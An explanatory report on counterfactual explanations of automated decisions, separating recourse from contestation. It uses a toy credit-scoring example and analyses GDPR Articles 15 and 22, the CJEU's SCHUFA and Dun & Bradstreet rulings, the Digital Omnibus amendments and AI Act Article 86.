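# Counterfactual explanations and the legal right to contest automated decisions

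## What are counterfactual explanations, recourse and contestation?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to an automated system's input that would have changed its decision. For example, a bank that refuses a loan might tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been 350 euros a month higher. Banks, employers and schools increasingly rely on software for such decisions, and counterfactuals are one of the few kinds of explanation that people without technical training can understand and use.

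An affected person (the person the decision is about) can use a counterfactual explanation in two ways. She can change her own circumstances to try to get a better decision next time, which researchers call recourse. Or she can demand that the organisation review, correct or revoke the existing decision because it was wrong or unlawful, which is called contestation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) grants a right to contest some automated decisions.

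### From features to a decision

Most of the research concerns a fixed classifier, a trained model that maps a set list of features to a score and, through a threshold, to a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes how such a classifier is built and used. A lender cannot observe whether an applicant will repay, but it can observe features that correlate with repayment, such as salary and existing debt. A learning algorithm uses the records of past borrowers to produce a function that estimates the probability of repayment from those features, and the lender approves everyone whose estimate clears a threshold. The lender chooses the threshold based on how much risk of error it will accept. Wherever it sets the threshold, it will reject some applicants who would have repaid and approve some who later default.

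A decision can be wrong because the lender has incorrect feature values for the applicant, or because the function gives the wrong output for correct values. Even an estimate that is perfect for people with these features as a group can be wrong about this particular applicant.

A toy lender makes the arithmetic easy to check:

Score = 0.04 × monthly income (in hundreds of euros) − 0.05 × debt (in thousands of euros) + 0.01 × months at current address

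Approval needs a score of at least 0.60. Real classifiers use more features and usually a more complex formula. An applicant earns 2,400 euros a month, owes 12,000 euros and has lived at her address for 10 months. Her score is 0.96 − 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.46, which is 0.14 too low, so the lender refuses her.

Since the three terms simply add up, dividing 0.14 by each weight gives the change that would close the gap through one feature alone. Three statements are therefore true at once:

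- With an income of 2,750 euros, she would have got the loan.
- With a debt of 9,200 euros, she would have got the loan.
- With 24 months at her address, she would have got the loan.

A combination of changes also works, since an income of 2,500 euros with a debt of 10,000 euros comes to exactly 0.60. This refusal therefore has more than one counterfactual, and much of the later argument builds on this.

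All of these counterfactuals are valid, meaning that they change the model's decision, but they can differ in quality. A counterfactual is plausible if it describes a combination of features found among real people, and actionable if it involves only changes the person can make. "Had you been three years younger" may be plausible, but nobody can act on it. A counterfactual is robust if it stays valid after small changes to the model, the data or the action taken.

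### The 2017 proposal

Counterfactual explanations entered the debate on automated decisions largely through Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). At the time, lawyers were arguing over whether the GDPR contained a "right to explanation", engineers doubted that anyone could explain a large neural network to a layperson, and companies did not want to reveal trade secrets. Wachter and her co-authors replied that an explanation can name the external facts on which a decision depended without describing the inside of the system. Their example is a person who earns £30,000 and is refused a loan, but would have got it on £45,000. In their general definition, a counterfactual says that the system would have returned a different score if some variables had taken different values and "all other variables had remained constant".

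Wachter and colleagues started from what an affected person might want to do. They proposed that an explanation should help the person understand why the decision was made, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a different result later. They argued that counterfactuals help with all three. They also wanted organisations to provide counterfactuals unconditionally, for favourable and unfavourable decisions alike, whether or not a human was involved in the decision. They read the GDPR as requiring much less than that.

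The word "counterfactual" comes from philosophy, where David Lewis and others analysed statements of the form "if A had been the case, B would have been" by looking at the possible worlds closest to ours. Wachter and colleagues borrow the notion of closeness but use it to make a more modest claim about how a decision-maker behaves. Suppose someone trusts a colleague because the colleague is a Capricorn. They would not have trusted the colleague if the colleague had been born under another sign, but this is a fact about the believer and is no evidence for astrology. Similarly, the toy lender would have approved the application if the debt had been 9,200 euros. This is a fact about the classifier, and it would be true even if debt had no bearing on who repays.

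### Finding the nearest input

To train a classifier, an algorithm holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights until the outputs fit. Wachter and colleagues turn this around. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the input:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the person's actual input, $x'$ the candidate counterfactual, $f_w$ the model with its weights $w$, and $y'$ the desired output. The prediction term $(f_w(x')-y')^2$ is large when the candidate's score is far from the target, and the distance term $d(x,x')$ grows as the candidate moves away from $x$. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the prediction term counts relative to the distance term. In practice, the search raises $\lambda$ step by step until the score is close enough to the target.

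For the distance they suggest, as a first choice, adding up the changes in all features after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how widely it varies in the population:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

A change of 1,000 euros then counts for little where debts vary widely and for more where they are similar. With invented spreads for the toy lender's customers, the three counterfactuals compare as follows.

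| Feature | Actual value | Counterfactual value | MAD (invented) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,400 | €2,750 | €500 | 0.70 |
| Debt | €12,000 | €9,200 | €7,000 | 0.40 |
| Months at address | 10 | 24 | 40 | 0.35 |

The nearest counterfactual is the one about the address. The search result for these numbers depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$, every step towards 0.60 adds more distance than it removes in prediction error, so the minimum is the applicant unchanged. At $\lambda=10$, the minimum is 1.5 months further on, with a score of 0.475. At $\lambda=100$, it is 12.75 months further on, with a score of 0.5875, and it approaches the full 14 months as $\lambda$ keeps growing.

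Which counterfactual is nearest depends on the distance function, which somebody has to choose. If the MAD for months at the address were 20 instead of 40, the address counterfactual would be at a distance of 0.70 and the debt counterfactual would be nearest. The applicant would then receive a different explanation, even though neither she nor the classifier had changed. If the lender kept the original MADs but squared the scaled changes before adding them, the nearest counterfactual would involve a small change to every feature: about 43 euros more income, 1,064 euros less debt and 7 more months. Summing absolute changes tends to concentrate the difference in few features. Wachter and colleagues prefer it because an explanation about one feature is easier to grasp than one about eight.

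Their own trial shows that a poor choice of distance can produce impossible counterfactuals. They trained a small neural network (941 weights) to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, the score on the LSAT entrance exam and race, which the data coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. For five students, they then searched for the nearest input with an average predicted grade. With unscaled squared distance, the search returned race values such as 0.9 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it returned grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6, which no student could have. With the MAD-weighted distance, the earlier grades did not change and the results became readable. One black student would have had an average predicted grade if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the LSAT. Race changed in the counterfactuals for both black students and for none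 of the white students, which is evidence that the predictions for those two depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the prediction depends.

Partly for this reason, Wachter and colleagues advise giving people several diverse counterfactuals rather than only the nearest one. They leave open how many would be enough and which ones to give.

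### Recourse

In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) called the third of those aims "recourse" and defined it as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering actionable input variables. Without recourse, someone denied credit because of their credit score will keep being denied for as long as the lender uses the model.

A counterfactual does not quite deliver this. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) separates two questions that a rejected applicant might ask. The first is what profile would have led to the loan, which a counterfactual explanation answers. The second is what actions would have produced that profile, which requires a recourse recommendation, that is, advice on what to do. Suppose the toy lender's applicant reads that 2,750 euros of income would have been enough, finds a job in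 another town at exactly that salary, and moves. Her months at the current address fall to zero, her new score is 1.10 − 0.60 + 0 = 0.50, and the lender refuses her again. The counterfactual was true, but it held "all other variables" constant, and moving changed her time at the address. The survey reviewed more than fifty technical papers, and the vast majority computed profiles rather than actions, mainly because working out the effects of an action requires knowing how the features influence one another.

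### Contestation

Wachter and colleagues noted that changing a future result "does not necessarily relate to the right to contest", since an unfavourable decision can still be accurate. A person who pays off a loan and applies again has not challenged the original decision. Later technical work has often been less careful about this distinction. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), for example, opens with the growing consensus that people need the means to challenge algorithmic decisions, and then presents recourse as the way to overturn them.

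Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestation. Recourse aims to change a future decision and assumes that the past one was unproblematic. It is cooperative, because the lender offers advice and the applicant trusts it. Contestation starts from the suspicion that something was wrong with a decision already made. It is adversarial, and the lender may have reasons to hope that the applicant never finds the mistake. They call a decision contestable when the affected person has information she can use as a basis for demanding its revocation, a term they use broadly to include review, correction and rerunning the procedure. Her evidence must be strong enough to trigger a review, but need not be strong enough to win it. Huang and Grote also distinguish both purposes from justification, which concerns whether anyone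 should be using the model on the population at all. Developers and institutions bear the burden of proof for justification, while the individual bears it in contestation.

Freiesleben and colleagues draw the same contrast in terms of what the lender is trying to predict, which is whether the applicant would repay. Under recourse, the applicant accepts that she would not have repaid and tries to change both that fact and the decision. Under contestation, she maintains that she would have repaid and wants the decision corrected.

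### One sentence, two purposes

A lender might tell a rejected applicant, "with a debt of 9,200 euros, you would have got the loan". If she really owes 12,000 euros, this is decent recourse advice, because her next application should succeed if she pays off 2,800 euros, provided the lender still uses the same model and nothing else has changed. But it gives her no ground for contesting the refusal, because it shows only that the lender counted a real debt against her.

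Now suppose that she owes only 9,000 euros and the lender failed to record a repayment of 3,000. The same sentence is useless as advice, since she cannot pay off a debt she does not have, but it is very useful for contesting the decision. She can see that her debt is already below the figure, and with the correct entry her score is 0.61. But the lender could equally have sent her the sentence about income, which is also true of the classifier. She would then look for better-paid work while the wrong entry stayed in the file. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, in a similar position. The bank has her debt-to-income ratio wrong, and nothing ensures that the counterfactual she receives will expose the error.

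Huang and Grote use the example of Kenji, a rejected job applicant, to show how recourse and contestation can require different counterfactuals. Kenji would have got the job if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. He can act on the first counterfactual by gaining experience, but it gives him no grounds for complaint. He cannot change his race, but the second counterfactual gives him a strong reason to demand that the employer revoke the decision. Huang and Grote expect this pattern to be common because recourse depends on features people can change, and the features a decision-maker may not lawfully or fairly use tend to be ones they cannot. They conclude that no one should expect a single counterfactual to serve both purposes.

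Most technical work since 2017 has focused on recourse, whereas the GDPR refers to contesting decisions. How far counterfactual explanations can satisfy legal rights to an explanation and, in some cases, to contest a decision depends on what the statutes require and who chooses the counterfactual that the applicant reads. It also depends on whether people who receive these explanations get decisions changed, and whether the method still works when the decision comes from a general-purpose model, such as a large language model following written instructions, which has no fixed list of features to vary.

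## What explanation does the GDPR entitle a person to?

Under the GDPR, a person who receives a fully automated decision with serious consequences can ask the organisation responsible to explain how it used her data to reach the result. The explanation must be clear enough for her to contest the decision. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final word on the meaning of EU law, suggested that a counterfactual could be one way to provide this explanation. The court did not require counterfactuals or set a standard for choosing among them.

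### Information about automated decisions

Articles 13, 14 and 15 require the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to tell people what it does with their data. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person herself, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. In both cases it must provide the information without waiting for a request. Article 15 lets the person ask for information later, including after a decision.

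All three articles contain the same clause requiring the controller to disclose that it makes automated decisions and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the decisions' significance and expected consequences for the person. Article 12 adds that this information must be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

The clause covers, at a minimum, the decisions described in Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to some kinds of automated decision. In the SCHUFA judgment (*OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023), the CJEU treated this right as a prohibition that binds controllers even if nobody invokes it. The prohibition applies if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, gives the automatic refusal of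 an online credit application as an example. The toy lender of the previous section therefore falls under Article 22 if its software refuses the applicant for scoring 0.46 instead of 0.60 and nobody looks at her file.

Article 22 does not apply if a human genuinely makes the decision, even if software prepared it, but a clerk who just clicks to confirm every refusal does not count as making the decision. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, the human must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and their involvement must be more than token. Some people affected by decisions that fall outside Article 22 because a human made them may still have a right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act.

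A controller may take solely automated decisions only when this is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) requires the controller to give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. If the controller relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, and the CJEU held that these include the same rights. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

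The right to contest is therefore part of the binding text, but Article 22 does not specify what counts as good grounds for contesting a decision or how the reviewer should assess those grounds. It also does not mention explanations.

### Did a right to explanation exist?

That omission started a long dispute. Recital 71 lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards, but recitals only help courts interpret the articles and don't create rights. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi therefore argued that the GDPR contained no right to have an individual decision explained. Articles 13 and 14 require a controller to provide information about "the logic involved" when it obtains data, typically before it has decided anything, so they argued that the phrase could only mean how the system works in general. They thought the same words should have the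 same meaning in Article 15.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is "meaningful" only if the person can do something with it, such as contest the decision. They read the articles themselves as containing a right to explanation, whatever the status of the recital. The wording allows both readings, and the CJEU did not choose between them until 2025.

### When a score is already a decision

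The court first had to deal with the problem that many lenders buy credit scores from an agency, so the lender and the agency can each point to the other when an applicant asks for an explanation.

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused the claimant, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

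The CJEU considered the three conditions of Article 22. It held that "decision" is a broad concept that can include calculating the probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA calculated that probability by automated profiling, which satisfied the second condition. The third condition requires a significant effect on the consumer. The score had one because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused almost all loan applications from consumers with insufficient scores. Calculating the score was therefore itself an automated decision whenever the lender "draws strongly" on it.

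The court also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not owe the applicant any information about the logic. The lender could not provide that information because it generally does not have it.

The ruling brings many credit scores under Article 22, including some that a bank employee looks at before signing the refusal. But its reach is uncertain because it rests on a finding about how German banks behave. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this factual finding turned the score into a decision. The court gave no figure for how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing on it "strongly". An agency could argue that the judgment does not apply to it if lenders regularly overrule its scores.

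### "The procedure and principles actually applied"

The CJEU considered what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency challenged the order in court, pleading trade secrecy, but the Federal Administrative Court ruled against it in October 2019, finding that it had told CK too little. The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and she could not work out from this how it had arrived at her score. The judgment became final, but the agency sent her nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, but the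 city refused, saying the agency had already done enough. She challenged the refusal before the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked the CJEU what the agency had to disclose.

There was also evidence that the explanation was false. The information CK received, including a score, showed that she had very good credit, yet the assessment sent to the phone operator led it to refuse her.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum information that CK should get. The list contained the data about her that the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. For the toy lender, this would mean the three weights and the three terms 0.96, −0.60 and 0.10. The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before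 and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the explanation she had received was accurate.

The CJEU instead began with the wording of Article 15 and compared its language versions. The word for "meaningful" emphasizes usefulness in Dutch, relevance in Romanian and importance in Spanish. The court decided that these meanings complement one another. For "logic", the Czech version uses a word for procedure and the Polish version a word for principles, and the court combined the two. A person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile.

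The court then held that the main purpose of the information about automated decisions is to let people express their view and contest the decision effectively, which they cannot fully do without understanding the reasons for it. Article 15 therefore contains "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for the person concerned. This settled the old dispute against Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, whose position was a reasonable reading of the text in 2017.

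The court concluded that having a complex system does not excuse a controller from its duty to explain. It also concluded that a controller cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every computing step, since neither is concise and intelligible. The following table applies the judgment to messages that the toy lender might send.

| Message to the applicant | Position after the ruling |
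|---|---|
| The scoring formula and nothing else | Not enough if the formula is complex |
| A full description of every step in the computation | Not enough |
| "We gave your data equal weighting" | Not enough in CK's case, according to the Austrian Federal Administrative Court |
| A plain account of which of her data the lender used and how they led to the result | Required |
| "With a debt of 9,200 euros, you would have got the loan" | A national court could find this transparent and intelligible enough |

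### What the "variation" passage supports

The last row of the table comes from one sentence in paragraph 62 of the judgment. The CJEU wrote that, in a case of profiling like this one, the Vienna court "could, inter alia," accept a statement of how far a variation in the person's data would have changed the result as "sufficiently transparent and intelligible." This describes a counterfactual, though the CJEU does not use the term. It is the strongest support that counterfactual explanations have received from the EU's highest court, but that support is limited.

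The sentence leaves the Vienna court free to accept a counterfactual but does not require one, and "inter alia" implies that other forms of explanation would also suffice. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise says only that informing the person of such a variation "could in particular be appropriate". An applicant cannot use this passage to insist on a counterfactual if the lender prefers to give another kind of explanation.

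One counterfactual would probably not be enough, either. In the paragraph just before, the court requires the controller to describe the procedure and principles in such a way that the person can understand which of her data it used. The sentence about a debt of 9,200 euros names only one of the toy lender's three features, so the applicant would not learn from it that her income and her time at the address mattered too. Paragraph 62 is most naturally read as being about the form of the explanation, because "transparent" and "intelligible" are the court's words for form. On that reading, the requirements on content still apply. One could also read the paragraph as an exception that makes a counterfactual sufficient by itself, but a lender that wants to be safe would list all the data it used and add counterfactuals to show how the data affected the result.

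The passage does not require the variation to meet any of the quality criteria from the technical literature, such as being actionable, plausible or the nearest one available. It also does not specify how many variations the person should see or who selects them. The toy lender could choose any of its three counterfactuals. If its formula included age, "had you been three years younger" would also describe a variation in the data that would have led to a different result.

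Even "a different result" is ambiguous. Elsewhere in the judgment, the court gives a credit profile, which an agency produces, as its example of a result. Suppose an agency had calculated the toy applicant's 0.46 and told her that with 1,000 euros less debt she would have scored 0.51. Her result would be different, but the lender would still refuse her because 0.51 is below its threshold, which the agency may not know. To learn what would have got her the loan, she also needs information about the threshold, and the passage does not clearly entitle her to it.

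Finally, the variation concerns "the personal data taken into account". This covers changes to the applicant's own data but not changes to the system, such as a different threshold or different weights. An explanation of this kind is therefore little help to an applicant who believes that her data are correct but the lender's rule is unfair.

The CJEU had to interpret the words "meaningful information" and had no reason to design an explanation method. A company that sends its customers counterfactuals cannot cite the judgment as proof that it has complied with Article 15.

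### Trade secrets

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both invoked trade secrecy. An Austrian statute supported Dun & Bradstreet's position by excluding access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret of the controller or a third party. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. Recital 63 mentions trade secrets as one limit on the right of access, but they must not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all.

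The court ruled that a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or the competent court. That authority or court, rather than the controller, then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much of the information the person may see.

A simple counterfactual about one applicant will seldom need this procedure, since it reveals very little about the formula. Controllers may object more strongly to providing many counterfactuals, because someone who collects enough of them can reconstruct parts of a model.

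The procedure places a burden on the person, who has to bring a case or a complaint and wait. In the meantime, she cannot see the material, though she would need it to argue for access. The Vienna court had asked which rights she should have if only the judge could see the information. The CJEU answered that the authority or court must balance the interests, but did not list any such rights.

### A pyrrhic victory?

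The legal scholar Metikos calls the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling a "pyrrhic victory for contestation". Metikos accepts that it clarifies how explanations should help people contest decisions. But Metikos argues that it also makes it harder for people to assess an AI system independently, because the court ruled out disclosing in-depth technical information and introduced a burdensome balancing procedure.

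"Excluded" somewhat overstates the judgment. The CJEU held that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, and it quoted the 2018 guidelines, under which controllers do not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. It did not forbid controllers from also providing the formula, or authorities from ordering them to do so. The difference may be small in practice, because few companies will volunteer their formula and an applicant who demands it now has little legal support.

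The criticism is most convincing on the question of whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be extensive enough for the person to check that the decision was really based on it. The expert's list of other scores served this purpose. The CJEU answered only in part. It confirmed that people can use their general right of access to check whether the data about them are correct. It also held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the procedure that actually produced the result. But it gave CK no way to check whether the next explanation is accurate. She became suspicious of the first one because it contradicted the refusal. A false explanation that fitted the refusal would have been much harder to detect.

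There is still a good case for the ruling. Companies can no longer argue that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of individual decisions, that their models are too complex to explain, or that national law on trade secrets relieves them of the duty. Most applicants would gain nothing from a formula with hundreds of weights, and a company could have used one to hide the information that mattered. Data protection authorities can still inspect the technical details, because they have the power to demand all the information they need for their tasks.

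On balance, the judgment helps the ordinary applicant, who mainly needs to understand what happened. It is much less help to an applicant who has a lawyer or a technical expert and wants to test the company's account, and such applicants are the most likely to win a contest. The process can also be slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after CK won in the Federal Administrative Court, and the case then had to go back to Vienna, because the CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute.

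### The proposed amendments

The articles may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as meant to cut compliance costs for businesses. The proposal would rewrite Article 22 and make it easier for controllers to refuse requests under Article 15.

The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that permits them only in the same three situations. The Austrian chamber of labour objected in AK Europa's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) that this abandons the general ban. The rewording alone would change less than this objection suggests, because automated decisions would still be prohibited in all other situations. More importantly, the Commission also proposed that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract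 even if a human could have made it. At present, an applicant can argue that the toy lender does not need software to refuse her, because a clerk could do the same calculation. The proposal would defeat this argument and let lenders rely on the contract exception more freely, though they would still have to offer her human review and the right to contest the decision.

National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were reluctant to rewrite Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed that an early Council text seemed to drop the change to the article's structure. In April a lobbying letter to the German government, *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), complained that the second Council text was practically the same as the current article. The Council's draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the phrase "right not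 to be subject to a decision" and retains the right to contest. But its recitals keep the Commission's main point, that a controller is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could take it.

The May draft leaves Article 15 unchanged but amends Article 12, which governs when a controller may charge for a request or refuse it. The Commission had proposed to let controllers do so when people use their right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender could have tried to use that rule against an applicant who wants an explanation to get her loan refusal overturned. She would have had a good reply, since the CJEU has held that contesting decisions is the main purpose of this right, but she might have needed a court to confirm it. The Council of the EU draft instead requires the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention. Its examples include offering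 to withdraw the request in return for some benefit and making a request with the intention of adversely affecting a judicial procedure. Companies might try to use the second example against people preparing a lawsuit.

Controllers that take automated decisions under Article 22 would still have to inform people in advance. Both versions relax Article 13 for some simple relationships, such as that between a craftsman and a client, but not for these controllers.

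The Council adopted its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026, five months after that draft, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the European Parliament should have its position in February, and negotiations can begin only then. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), a joint draft report by two parliamentary committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier committee draft proposed. Until the Parliament and the Council agree on a text, Articles 15 and 22 continue to apply as the CJEU has interpreted them.

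## What do the AI Act, credit law and rules outside the EU add?

The GDPR's right to an explanation is weakest where a person makes the final decision. If an employee of the lender in the example reads the whole file and refuses the loan without drawing strongly on the score, the GDPR gives the applicant no clear right to one.

Three newer EU laws cover decisions of this kind: the AI Act, the Consumer Credit Directive and the Platform Work Directive. The AI Act gives people only a right to an explanation, while the two directives also give them a right to a review. Rules in the UK and California still concentrate on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. US credit law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, however they reached the decision.

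### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is mostly product law. It sets duties for organisations that place AI systems on the market (providers) and those that use them (deployers). The European Commission's original proposal gave no individual rights to the people these systems affect. The right to an explanation was added during the negotiations with little discussion, according to *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. The current wording is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, on the Commission's website.

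The right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex covers biometrics, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. It also covers critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes that category. Essential services include assessing people's creditworthiness, so the toy lender's classifier is on the list if an algorithm learned its weights from past borrowers. If the lender's staff had written the formula themselves, it would probably not count as an AI system, though the GDPR would still apply.

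A provider can exempt a listed system that it judges to pose no significant risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares an assessment that someone else makes. AlgoSoc warns that organisations could use this exemption to avoid explaining their systems. The warning matters little for credit scoring, because a credit score is a profile of someone's finances and the Act always treats a listed system that profiles people as high-risk. The exemption matters more for software that sorts documents or checks files for completeness.

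Next, the deployer must have taken a decision "on the basis of the output" of the system. The provision does not contain the word "solely", which limits Article 22 of the GDPR. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation, describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the output, but that word is not in the provision either. According to Kowalski's summary in *AI Act* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk. The right therefore covers a decision even when an employee considers the score and then decides for herself. It must have some limit, since an employee who refuses a loan because of a forged payslip and never opens the score has not based the decision on it.

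The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must believe that these effects harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the text, the test is her own view, though a court may require that view to be reasonable. An applicant could cite the right to non-discrimination or, as BEUC suggests, consumer protection, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes.

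If these conditions hold, the deployer must explain two things to her in a clear and meaningful way: what part the AI system played in reaching the decision, and what the decision's main elements were. To explain the system's role, the toy lender might write that its software scored the application at 0.46, that approval normally requires 0.60, and that a credit officer with the power to approve applications with lower scores read the file and decided not to approve this one. The main elements would include anything the officer found in the file that was not part of the classifier's input.

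A counterfactual is an imperfect fit for this second duty, because here the officer makes the decision. The lender can truthfully say that a debt of 9,200 euros would have raised the applicant's score to the 0.60 threshold. To say that the applicant would have got the loan, it would also need to know what the officer would have done. The officer might still have refused, perhaps because of a gap in the applicant's employment.

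Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation, but no right to contest the decision or have it reviewed. According to recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, but those rights have to come from other laws. Under Article 85, anyone who suspects an infringement of the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, but that authority supervises AI systems and has no duty to reopen a loan application.

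BEUC wants the Commission to issue guidelines that link the two provisions, so that a consumer first asks for an explanation and then complains if it reveals a breach. It also wants deployers to explain decisions without being asked, and to give reasons for any refusal within a short deadline, since Article 86 sets none. BEUC argues that an explanation should also enable consumers to spot missing human oversight or biased data. Article 86 supports the claim about oversight fairly well, because oversight is part of the system's role. But it is hard to see how the main elements of one decision would reveal bias in the training data.

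### Does Article 86 apply yet?

In July 2026 the EU adopted the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, but it is still negotiating the GDPR amendments. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which contain the main duties for high-risk systems. For systems listed in Annex III, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

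Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application. The amended list of dates, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, keeps that date and makes no exception for Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also notes that the general date has not changed.

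An applicant who invokes Article 86 now will meet two objections. First, a lender could argue that no system is legally "high-risk" until December 2027, because Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, is in the postponed Section 1. The applicant can reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislature could have postponed Article 86 by name.

The second objection is stronger. Under the amended Article 111(2), the AI Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market before the start date of Chapter III only if the design of those systems changes significantly after that date. Every credit-scoring system in use in December 2026 was on the market before December 2027. Read literally, the provision exempts the deployer of such a system from Article 86 both now and after December 2027, unless its design changes significantly.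 A lender that only retrains its model on newer data would say that it has not changed the design. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest.

The grace period probably covers Article 86, because the binding text exempts operators from "this Regulation" without distinguishing between duties. An applicant could argue for a narrower reading based on Recital 39 of the amending regulation, which explains the grace period as a way to give providers time and to spare existing products new requirements and certification. Explaining a decision to one person requires neither a redesign nor a certificate. A court could accept this argument, but a recital cannot override the binding text. If the literal reading prevails, Article 86 will have little effect before December 2027, or possibly until much later for older systems.

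### How much does it add to the GDPR?

Paragraph 3 limits the right further. The right applies "only to the extent that" other EU law does not already provide it, and lawyers disagree about how much of the right remains.

Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, expects Article 86 of the AI Act to add fairly little to the GDPR. Almost every AI decision about a person involves personal data, and since the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling the GDPR has required controllers to explain both the procedure and the result. Radtke thinks Article 86 remains useful mainly because it requires an explanation of the AI system's role. If several systems contributed to a decision, for instance, knowing how they interacted could help someone bring a product liability claim.

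AlgoSoc also finds a large overlap but identifies two gaps in the GDPR: decisions that use no personal data, such as those based on anonymised location records, and decisions that are only partly automated. Article 22 will often not apply, for example, when a public body uses an algorithm to select benefit recipients whom officials then investigate for fraud. *Déjà vu?* (2025), a journal article comparing the two laws, similarly concludes that Article 86 complements the GDPR's protection.

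Radtke is more convincing about personal data, because it is hard to decide something about an identifiable person without using data about them. But Radtke also treats the two rights as nearly identical in scope, which gives too little weight to the word "solely" in Article 22. If a human official consults software and then refuses someone, that person can get an explanation only under Article 86 or a more specific law, unless courts extend Article 15 beyond the decisions that Article 22 covers, as Article 15's wording permits. Article 86 therefore adds substantial protection, since many employers, schools and public authorities keep a human in the process.

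### The Consumer Credit Directive

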